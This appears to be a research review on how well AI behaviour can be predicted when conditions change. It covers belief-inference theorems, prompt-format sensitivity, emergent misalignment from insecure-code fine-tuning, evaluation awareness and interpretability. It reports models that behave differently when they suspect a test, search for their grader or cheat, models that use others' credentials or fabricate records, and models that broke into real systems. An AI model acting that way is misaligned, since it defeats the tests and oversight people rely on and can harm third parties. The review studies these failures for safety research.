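The third theorem covers an agent who learns that the rule for blood pressure has changed but not what the new rule is. Whatever the records contain, the observer cannot then exclude any preference gap from −1 to 1. Suppose that under a given treatment some patients recover only at a blood pressure of 1, others recover only at 0, and the rest never recover. Some mixture of these three groups can reproduce any record, but the unknown rule might give everyone in the first two groups the wrong blood pressure, so that nobody recovers. If the third group always recovers instead, a suitable mixture can again reproduce the record, but the unknown rule might give everyone else the right blood pressure, so that everybody recovers. Either case could hold in the agent's model for either treatment.

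The observer is uncertain how the agent interprets the change. An agent that hadn't noticed any change would keep using its old model, and the observer could predict its choice from the old records, though the choice might be bad.

Some data from the new setting can make the agent predictable again. In the fourth theorem, the observer and the agent both learn how often each kind of case occurs there, but not how the treatments work. Suppose the hospital starts treating older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training. For patients with that blood pressure, the lower bounds on the two gaps are −0.55 and −1. The observer still can't exclude either treatment, but the first bound is better than the −1 she would have without the new data. As the share rises to 100%, the bounds approach the −0.4 and −0.8 of the drug example. The theorem's condition is sufficient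 but not necessary, so an agent may be more predictable than these bounds suggest.

Observed behaviour settles even less about some of the agent's other beliefs. Bellot and colleagues count an agent as intending to be fair to a person if, in the agent's own model, a decision would have had the same expected utility had that person belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with either perfect fairness in this sense or a large degree of unfairness. Beliefs about harm are more constrained. In the medical example, the records imply that the AI believes treatment 1 deprives between 0 and 40% of patients of a recovery that treatment 0 would have given them.

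### Relaxing the assumptions

Real systems won't satisfy the assumptions exactly. Bellot and colleagues therefore recalculate the bounds for agents whose model is slightly wrong or whose goal differs from the one the observer can see:

| Assumption about the medical AI | Lowest gap, 1 over 0 | Lowest gap, 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, known goal | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Approximate grounding, with an error of up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
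| Proxy goal that agrees with at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |

For approximate grounding, they let the probabilities in the agent's model differ from the real ones by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, so no event's probability is off by more than 0.1. They estimated the bounds by randomly sampling such distributions. Shifting the relevant probabilities by the full 0.1 gives slightly lower values, −0.6 and −0.9.

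A proxy goal is one the agent pursues instead of the intended goal because the two went together in training. In the example, the AI uses its own measure of health, which counts a patient as healthy in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure does. The bounds are then 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 and 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals relate, both bounds are −1 and the records are useless.

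An agent may also be too imprecise to notice small differences in utility. For such an agent, the observer can exclude a decision only if an alternative is better by more than some threshold λ, instead of by more than zero. This makes no difference in the medical example, because the observer already couldn't exclude either treatment.

Extra knowledge of causes, by contrast, can make the agent's choice predictable. Suppose the observer knows, and the agent's model also implies, that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Patients whose blood pressure was already 1 then show what will happen to everyone at that level. Treatment 1 has an expected utility of 1 and treatment 0 has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent will choose treatment 1. The agent acts on its own model, so the observer can't predict this choice just by being right about the world.

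### Inferring beliefs from a language model's answers

Bellot and colleagues prove what an observer can't rule out, but they don't measure how well attributed beliefs predict the behaviour of real systems. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, published in September, did this for nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They asked about 500 cases in each of three domains:

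- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, based on data from an American health survey
- whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, based on what another player could see of the game
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result

For each case, a model gave 16 separate answers. Three were judgements of probability: a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between ranges. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of these were four choices, each presented in three ways. For example, the model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. It might instead be asked whether to screen if missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary screening, or whether to accept a bet that won four points if the patient had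 the disease and lost one if not. A rational agent that cares only about the average result should treat these three as the same choice.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. A high enough value of this number can't be allowed to mean anything at all, or one number could encode any pattern of answers, so they required the probability of each "yes" decision to rise steadily with the belief. To predict decisions with thresholds that the observer had stated, they used

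logit(probability of "yes") = α + β × [logit(belief) − logit(threshold)],

where logit(x) is ln[x/(1 − x)]. The constant β measures how sharply the model's choices depend on its belief. Suppose α is 0 and a model's other answers imply a belief of 25%. If β is 5, it will say yes about 81% of the time at a threshold of 20% and about 12% of the time at a threshold of 33.3%. If β is 1, these figures are 57% and 40%, and the belief says much less about what the model will do.

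In the main test, the observer saw a model's probability judgements about a new case and predicted its decisions, or the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Allowing a second hidden number, or a more flexible relation between belief and choice, made almost no difference.

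Smolin and Wilder then tested whether the formula generalised. They fitted it to two of the three ways of putting the choice and predicted the third, fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and then did both at once. For the most capable models, the formula still ordered cases almost perfectly, and its predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Accuracy fell significantly for the weaker models. One exception was Werewolf, where predictions explained less of the variance when the observer had only the probability judgements from that domain.

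The weaker models' choices also depended more on the wording. Many of them needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice without one, an effect largely absent in the strongest models. For the best models, one stated probability gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so asking a model for a probability was nearly as good as inferring its belief from many decisions.

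The trained model doesn't fully determine the belief, however. In a further experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, the researchers had each model write five pieces of reasoning about the same case, then sampled five probability estimates after each piece. About half the variation in the estimates for a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. A forecaster who knows only the model and the question therefore lacks relevant information, because the model has yet to write the reasoning that will affect its answer.

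### Do the formal limits and the empirical success conflict?

Smolin and Wilder's observer has information that the observer in the theorems lacks. Even when she predicts choices in an unfamiliar domain, she sees some of the model's answers about the case she is predicting. She takes the relation between belief and choice from other domains, but infers the model's belief from its behaviour in the new domain. The hospital in the medical example has not seen how its AI responds to any patients on the second drug.

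The screening decision also requires less information, because screening a patient doesn't change whether he has kidney disease. A rational agent needs only the probability of disease and the stated costs. The medical AI needs the expected outcome of each treatment at a blood pressure that most of its patients never had. These expectations depend on its beliefs about causes, which the records don't determine. So a system's behaviour can be easier to predict in an unfamiliar domain than in a familiar one where someone has changed a single cause.

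The theorems also don't show how often a forecast will be wrong. They cover every internal model that fits the records, however strange, without assigning any of them a probability, which Bellot and colleagues mention as a possible limitation. If training tends to produce models like A and rarely produces ones like B, a forecaster who expects the AI to keep recommending treatment 1 will usually be right. To find out, researchers could train many agents on the same records, change one mechanism and count how many choose as predicted. Smolin and Wilder's success isn't evidence about this, because their tests involved single decisions about a fact that was already settled.

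The hospital could ask its AI how many patients on the second drug it would expect each treatment to cure. The answers would bear directly on the preference gap, which the records don't settle. Bellot and colleagues leave such answers out of their analysis because a system may not do what it says. Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models' stated probabilities were a good guide to their decisions, but those models had no obvious reason to misreport what they expected. Looking inside the network might provide a check, although more than one account of how it works may fit the evidence. Before relying on the AI's answers, the hospital could record what the AI says it will do under changes that are safe to make, then compare that with what it does.

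## When do the other things stop being equal?

The hospital at least knows that its patients will start taking a second drug, but developers often don't notice that their test results depend on a condition until it changes. This has happened with prompt layout, training on a narrow task, models that recognise tests, and a test environment that was not what the testers believed. Some of these failures were much easier to foresee than others.

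### The layout of a prompt

Researchers who compare language models usually put every question in the same format, such as the label "Passage:", then a text, then the label "Answer:". They assume the format makes no difference as long as the meaning stays the same.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested this clause on 53 tasks. They kept the wording and changed only formatting such as capital letters, spacing, punctuation and the numbering of options. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions still had large gaps. The format could also change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least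 two points in one format, there was a 14% chance the other led by at least two points in a different one.

Some of this kind of variation comes from how answers are marked. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted the permitted answer with the highest probability as the model's answer, whatever the model would actually have written. Other automatic methods search the reply for an exact string such as "(B)", so they may mark "the second option" wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 formats. They compared automatic marking with marking by another language model, which judged whether a reply meant the same as the correct answer.

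On one set of science questions, Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% with automatic marking, depending on the format, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between formats rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the automatic marking already recognised equivalent expressions, the rankings were stable with either method. The older results had therefore depended on a second clause, that the marking recognises a right answer however the model expresses it.

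Hua and colleagues did not retest LLaMA-2-13B, so we can't say how much of the 76 points came from marking. Judges might also be sensitive to wording, and *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure this. But a second judge gave Hua's team nearly the same results, and human markers largely agreed with the judge.

The human marking also showed that in 73% of the questions, the model's answers were either right in all 12 formats or wrong in all 12. The format affected whether the answer was right in the other 27%, and in 48% of a set of very hard science questions. These changes mostly cancel out in the total score, so a developer can forecast a modern model's score in a new format fairly safely, but not its answer to a particular question.

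The marking errors were foreseeable, since anyone who read the replies marked wrong could have found them. It was much harder to foresee which formats would cause trouble, because a format that worked well for one model often didn't for another, as Sclar and colleagues found. But they could be found by trying many formats, and testing GPT-3.5 on 320 of them cost less than $10 per task on average. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores instead of a single number.

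### Side effects of narrow training

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning on one task can change the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, even though one would expect that behaviour to stay about the same. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case of this, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security vulnerability and did not mention it. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or expressed a willingness to kill people.

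Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate depends on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions that the team registered in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to a new question of the same kind.

Betley's team used two control sets to find out which feature of the data caused the misalignment. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause it. In the "educational" set, the answers were still insecure, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. The model trained on this set also passed the original tests. The cause therefore seemed to be what the insecure code implied about the assistant's intentions.

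Later work showed that the original control result holds only for questions without cues from the training prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that adding the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" to the prompt made the educational model misaligned a small fraction of the time. The sentence had no such effect on the model before fine-tuning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found significant misalignment in an educational version of GPT-4.1 when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts.

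Dubiński and colleagues produced the same pattern in other ways. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the figure was 25% when they told the model to write its answers as Python strings. Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations did not reliably remove the problem. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have thought these models were safe.

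The effect is also less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, and compared each with a version fine-tuned on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models did so consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment yet. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping training early. Early stopping worked less well under adversarial prompts. An early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as the version trained on secure code, but an early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

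Insecure code may be a weak trigger of misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects caused more misalignment than insecure code did. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found misalignment in every model and subject it tested, at rates of about 17% to 35%.

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays, and that a character who hands over bad code without saying so also behaves badly elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the internal pattern for such a character exists before fine-tuning, which would explain why so little data can bring the character out.

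In 2024 a developer could have known that fine-tuning often weakens a model's safety training, but she would have had little reason to expect that fine-tuning a model on insecure code would lead it to praise Nazis. Such effects may be predictable now that researchers know what to look for. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

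### Models that recognise tests

Safety tests rely on the clause that a model behaves in a test much as it would in use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls this a "silent assumption". The assumption can fail if a model detects signs of a test, such as made-up data or an obstacle that looks planted, and responds to them. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for the ability to recognise a test.

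Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experimental training run that Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, studied with OpenAI and reported on in September 2025. The rate rose from 2% early in the run to 20.6% late in it. The run used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, and seems to have been meant to improve the model's capabilities. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) discusses a cleaner comparison between two versions of an open model. Both had the same data and the same earlier training, but one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning and mentioned being tested roughly twice as often.

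A model could recognise a test without behaving differently, so the researchers at Apollo and OpenAI checked for an effect by editing a model's reasoning partway through. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they deleted remarks about being tested and less common when they inserted them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting results from other studies. One study of open models found that stated awareness had little effect, while another found that it made a model refuse more often.

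Models can behave worse in tests than in real use, the reverse of what people mostly worry about. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar real programming sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered. Models respected the warning 61% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the purpose, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The researchers did not assign these guesses at random, and the match between tests and real sessions was only approximate. But the result agrees with *Not All Eval-Awareness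 Is Equal* (2026), which argues that different beliefs about a test have different effects on behaviour.

A little arithmetic shows how misleading a test can be. Suppose a model breaks a rule 2% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 20% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of test cases and 10% of real ones, the rates will be

- in testing: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6%
- in use: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.2%

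If the 2% and the 20% are swapped, the test will make the model look worse than it is. A forecaster could correct for this if she knew all four numbers, but what models say about being tested is an incomplete measure of their awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes models that were trained on documents about how tests work and then scored as safer, though they never mentioned a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can tell.

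Economists face a similar problem. In 1976 Robert Lucas criticised using relations estimated from past data to forecast the effects of a new policy. Those relations depend on people's decisions, which can change when policy changes. The classic example is the post-war link between inflation and unemployment. If a government raises inflation every year to create jobs, employers learn that the price rises reflect general inflation and stop hiring more workers in response to them.

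The way developers test and train a model is like a policy in this respect. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a feedback loop in which training on tests makes later tests less reliable. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial situations very similar to ones used in its training. Over the later stages of training, the model went from mentioning a test in 20% of these situations to mentioning one in 80%.

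The comparison with Lucas is inexact. Employers can change their minds as soon as they hear of a new policy, but a model's parameters stay fixed between rounds of training. Its response to a new test therefore depends on what it has already learned and the information in the prompt. Lucas's followers also addressed the problem by basing forecasts on people's goals and constraints, which should stay the same when policy changes, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be in a language model.

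A relation that holds for one version of a model may fail for the next. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, the cheating rate fell from 57% to 53% of attempts for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. The experiment was small and took only a couple of days. Four days earlier, peralice had described this kind of situational awareness as missing from current models.

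Researchers foresaw this kind of failure in general terms. Hobbhahn says that people had thought for years about models that try to work out what their training rewards, but he had not expected models to search for their grading program as early as 2025. It would also have been hard to predict that OpenAI's models would do worse in a test than in use.

### Could a list of clauses be complete?

Testers can also be wrong about the test itself. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that models in six test runs had broken into the real systems of three organisations, because a misconfiguration had left the runs connected to the internet when everyone assumed they were offline. Checking the connection beforehand could have revealed the mistake.

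Each of these failures suggests a clause for the next forecast. The format must have been tested, the prompt must contain no cues from harmful training data, the model must not misclassify real use as a test, and the network settings must be as described. A complete list of conditions is possible in principle, because a model accepts a limited amount of text, so the number of possible prompts is finite and one could list what the model does with each. But that list would be too long to use. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of only 100 tokens. A list short enough to use must end with something like "and nothing else makes a difference", which makes the condition indefinite again.

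Everything that affects a model's reply acts through the input, the parameters or the machine that runs the program. This is much less useful than knowing that disturbances of the metal bar act through stress, because nobody can calculate from a text which of its details will matter. Any list of those details also goes out of date when developers retrain the model. If a forecaster knows only that some condition has changed, past behaviour may not rule out any future behaviour, as the theorem on unspecified shifts proved for one kind of agent.

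Varied testing can still show how much the list is likely to be missing. Suppose a tester draws 60 conditions at random from a large pool of formats, languages and types of user, tests each thoroughly and finds no failures. She can then use the zero-failure bound to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of the conditions in the pool cause failures that her tests would detect.

If she does find failures, she can estimate the chance that the next one will have a new cause. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of causes seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures. If she has traced 200 failures to their causes and 12 of the causes appeared only once, about 6% of further failures should have new causes. This assumes that the later failures come from the same mixture of conditions.

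Varying several conditions together also helps, since some failures need a combination. Thirty yes-or-no conditions have more than a billion combinations, so a tester can only sample them, and random sampling tends to miss rare triggers. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 3,000 prompts has about a 74% chance of missing it. Dubiński and colleagues found their triggers because they knew what was in the training data and wrote questions that resembled it. Developers can do the same with their own data, but outside testers usually can't.

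OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits in which AI agents with a large computing budget search for failures. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that fabricated records. An audit like this can add clauses to the list, but it can't show how often a failure will happen, because the auditors look for conditions that cause failures. Monitoring measures how often the failures it detects happen under real conditions, but it detects them only after they have happened.

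## Does partial knowledge of the mechanism improve prediction?

Audits and monitoring can find failures without showing what causes them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside a network for a simpler procedure that it follows. If they find one, a forecaster can use it, as well as past outputs, to judge whether a new case is like the old ones.

### Testing a claim about a mechanism

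A network contains too many numbers for a list of them to explain it. Researchers therefore propose a small causal model and match each of its variables to a part of the network. They then check whether changing that part has the effect the small model predicts. If it always does, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network.

The usual check is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input and record the values in the chosen part. They then run it on another input, but replace that part's values with the recorded ones. They make the same swap in the small model. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network and the small model give the same output.

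Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task about two pairs of symbols. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs differ, and otherwise "no". Their small model first determines whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. A network adapted from theirs takes four numbers, x₁ to x₄, and calculates

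h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

The sums d₁ = h₁ + h₂ and d₂ = h₃ + h₄ are the sizes of the differences within the pairs. The output is

y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂)),

where zero means "yes" and anything higher means "no". The small model's variable for the first pair corresponds to h₁ and h₂, which are equal when the pair matches.

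On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), d₁ is 0, d₂ is 1 and y is 0.01, so the answer is "no". On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. If a researcher puts these values into the run on (1, 1, 0, 1), d₁ becomes 1, y falls to 0 and the answer changes to "yes". The small model also gives "yes", because both pairs now count as different.

A rival explanation is that the network compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. If every input is 0 or 1, this procedure gives the right answer in all 16 cases, so we need the hidden values to rule it out. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both leave h₁ to h₄ at zero, although x₁ equals x₃ only in the first. The hidden layer therefore doesn't preserve whether x₁ equals x₃, which the rival procedure needs.

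For the new numbers 1, 2, 1, 3, the original procedure gives "yes" and the rival gives "no". The network answers "yes". The weights also show where the network will fail. If one difference is more than 199 times the other, y rises above zero even though both pairs differ, so the network wrongly answers "no" on 0, 1, 0, 200. The small model alone would have missed this error because it records only whether each pair matches, while the network's answer also depends on the size of the difference.

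If testers found a variable inside a language model that records whether a request is illegal, and showed that changing it changes whether the model refuses, they would have a reason to expect the model to refuse illegal requests worded in new ways. They could also check whether putting a request inside a story changes the variable, whereas the biologists in Strevens's example could not tell whether the ravens' usual mechanism was at work.

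Trained networks are harder to match to the small model than the hand-built one. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the two-pairs task, no group of units matched the small model's variables directly. A match appeared only after a rotation of the layer's values, which mixes the units together. A method called distributed alignment search learns this rotation by trying to make swaps produce the outputs that the small model predicts.

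### Many explanations that pass the same tests

A network may compute the same output in two ways at once. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two units, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher fixes either unit at 0, the other still gives every correct answer. "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" therefore both reproduce the behaviour, and the researcher can't choose between them by preferring the smallest explanation. Only an explanation with both units predicts the results of two further interventions. Setting A to 0 when the input is 1 leaves the output at 1, and setting A to 1 when the input is 0 raises it to 1.

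Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives in networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and has two hidden layers of three units each. They searched in two ways:

- **Starting from the network.** They looked for circuits, or sub-networks, that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and then for ways to read the units as logic gates. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 explanations.
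- **Starting from an algorithm.** They took just two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and both algorithms had some.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm method. No network had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

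Later studies suggest that the problem extends to language models, but they disagree about how much it matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different but functionally interchangeable circuits for the same task in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and got circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If that holds generally, the explanation is least settled for low-confidence answers, where a forecaster most needs help.

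Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that several explanations may be equally usable. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not care which explanation is true.

This reply holds as long as the explanations agree about the new case. The two procedures for comparing symbols agree on every input of zeros and ones but not on 1, 2, 1, 3. A forecaster with several surviving explanations can therefore work out what each implies and predict only where they agree, like the observer in Bellot and colleagues' theorems. But with 910,000 explanations, she can't be sure she has considered the one that disagrees.

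### When almost any algorithm fits

Rotation is a mild way of rearranging a layer's values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any reversible function instead. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
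- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of values leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the proof works because every input produces a different pattern in each layer. A complicated enough function can use that pattern as a label to look up the value the algorithm's variable should have. It can also map each swapped combination to a pattern that makes the network give the required answer.

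The experiments went further by including networks that could not do the task. One task was to complete a sentence in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find something and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm works out the order of the names and picks the right one. Sutter's team tried to match it to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest sizes learn the task. With a flexible non-linear function, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% for randomly initialized models of every size. On the two-pairs task, an untrained network reached over 80%.

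The claim that "the network follows this algorithm under some matching" faces the same charge of emptiness as a ceteris-paribus law such as "the model refuses unless something interferes". The claim is false of many trained networks if the matching has to use separate groups of units, but if any matching will do, it is true even of a network with random parameters and so gives no reason to expect one output over another. Geiger and colleagues cite Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that loose standards for carrying out a computation make such claims trivial.

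The obvious remedy is to restrict the matching, usually to rotations or other linear functions. In Sutter and colleagues' largest model, the linear match improved along with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only after full training. A test of a real mechanism should behave roughly this way, though the researchers admit they can't justify this intuition formally. Linear functions also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear functions can add something the model lacks. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear functions also find false pathways, which link causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher expected. A more flexible function could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

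Researchers can also restrict the matching too much, and then they will miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly. Some small recurrent networks store sequences this way. In 2025, Geiger's team knew of no such variable in a pre-trained large language model, but researchers had mostly looked for variables stored linearly.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes stricter criteria for the explanation itself. It should be about the network, refer to real things inside it, trace causes step by step and be falsifiable. The paper also distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the network's at each layer. Explanatory faithfulness excludes explanations that get the right answer by a different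 route. But researchers still have to choose which network values count as a match for "the first pair is the same", and Sutter's team showed that this choice could make the test uninformative. Falsifiability seems more useful here, provided that researchers fix the matching before they see the new cases.

Sutter's team fitted the non-linear function on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, where it scored poorly. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect function exists, but not that anyone can find it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the main experiments the functions did work on unseen sentences, so they fail only when the new inputs are different enough.

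### Predicting what happens on shifted inputs

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether evidence from inside a model could predict which of its answers would be wrong. They used five tasks, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and changed the inputs in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer but did lower accuracy.

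Their best method, counterfactual simulation, reuses the interchange intervention. In the sentence task, the key variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. The researchers take the variable's value from the model's run on a new sentence and insert it into runs on sentences the model has already completed correctly. If those runs reliably produce the name the variable specifies, the model probably computed the variable properly for the new sentence. The method doesn't require knowing the right answer to the new sentence.

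They compared this with the probabilities the model gave its own answers, and with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise wrong answers from internal values without regard to their causal role. The score is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. One shift from each task gives an idea of the results:

| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before and after | Best confidence score | Probe on the prompt's last token | Counterfactual simulation |
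|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price in a range? New currency format | 96% to 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Who receives the object? Names in another language | 98% to 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 90% to 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions with distracting text | 65% to 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 97% to 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

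Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts, and its average score was 13.84% higher than those of earlier methods. The gains were largest where researchers understood the mechanism well. For exam questions, they knew little beyond the multiple-choice format, and on unshifted exam questions the method scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 that confidence scored. In the last row of the table, the method's lead over confidence is smaller than its variation between runs.

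Details of the method also mattered. On the prices, a version that used only the first few words of the output scored 0.624, no better than confidence. The version in the table requires knowing which words contain the answer. A method that takes less computation, because it reads the variable's value without making swaps, scored only 0.611 when the names changed language.

Parts of the network that scored well on interchange interventions generally predicted errors well too, but this pattern did not hold among the highest scorers. Some parts had almost perfect interchange accuracy and still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes those parts easily whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest using predictive success to choose between explanations that score equally well on interchange interventions.

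This is useful for catching wrong answers, but it isn't quite a forecast, because the model has to process the new input first.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made a prediction that needed no new inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, a model could succeed either by counting, which accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. Counting accepts the string "())(()", which has three of each bracket, but the nesting check rejects it because the second closing bracket has no matching opening bracket. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so their accuracy didn't show which rule a model would follow on new ones.

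The internal evidence improved prediction. Attention heads set how much each earlier token contributes to a calculation. In some models, certain heads picked out the places in familiar strings where more brackets had closed than opened. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Knowing whether a model had these heads also improved predictions beyond those based on its depth and training settings. The researchers found a similar link in 79 models that turned English statements into questions.

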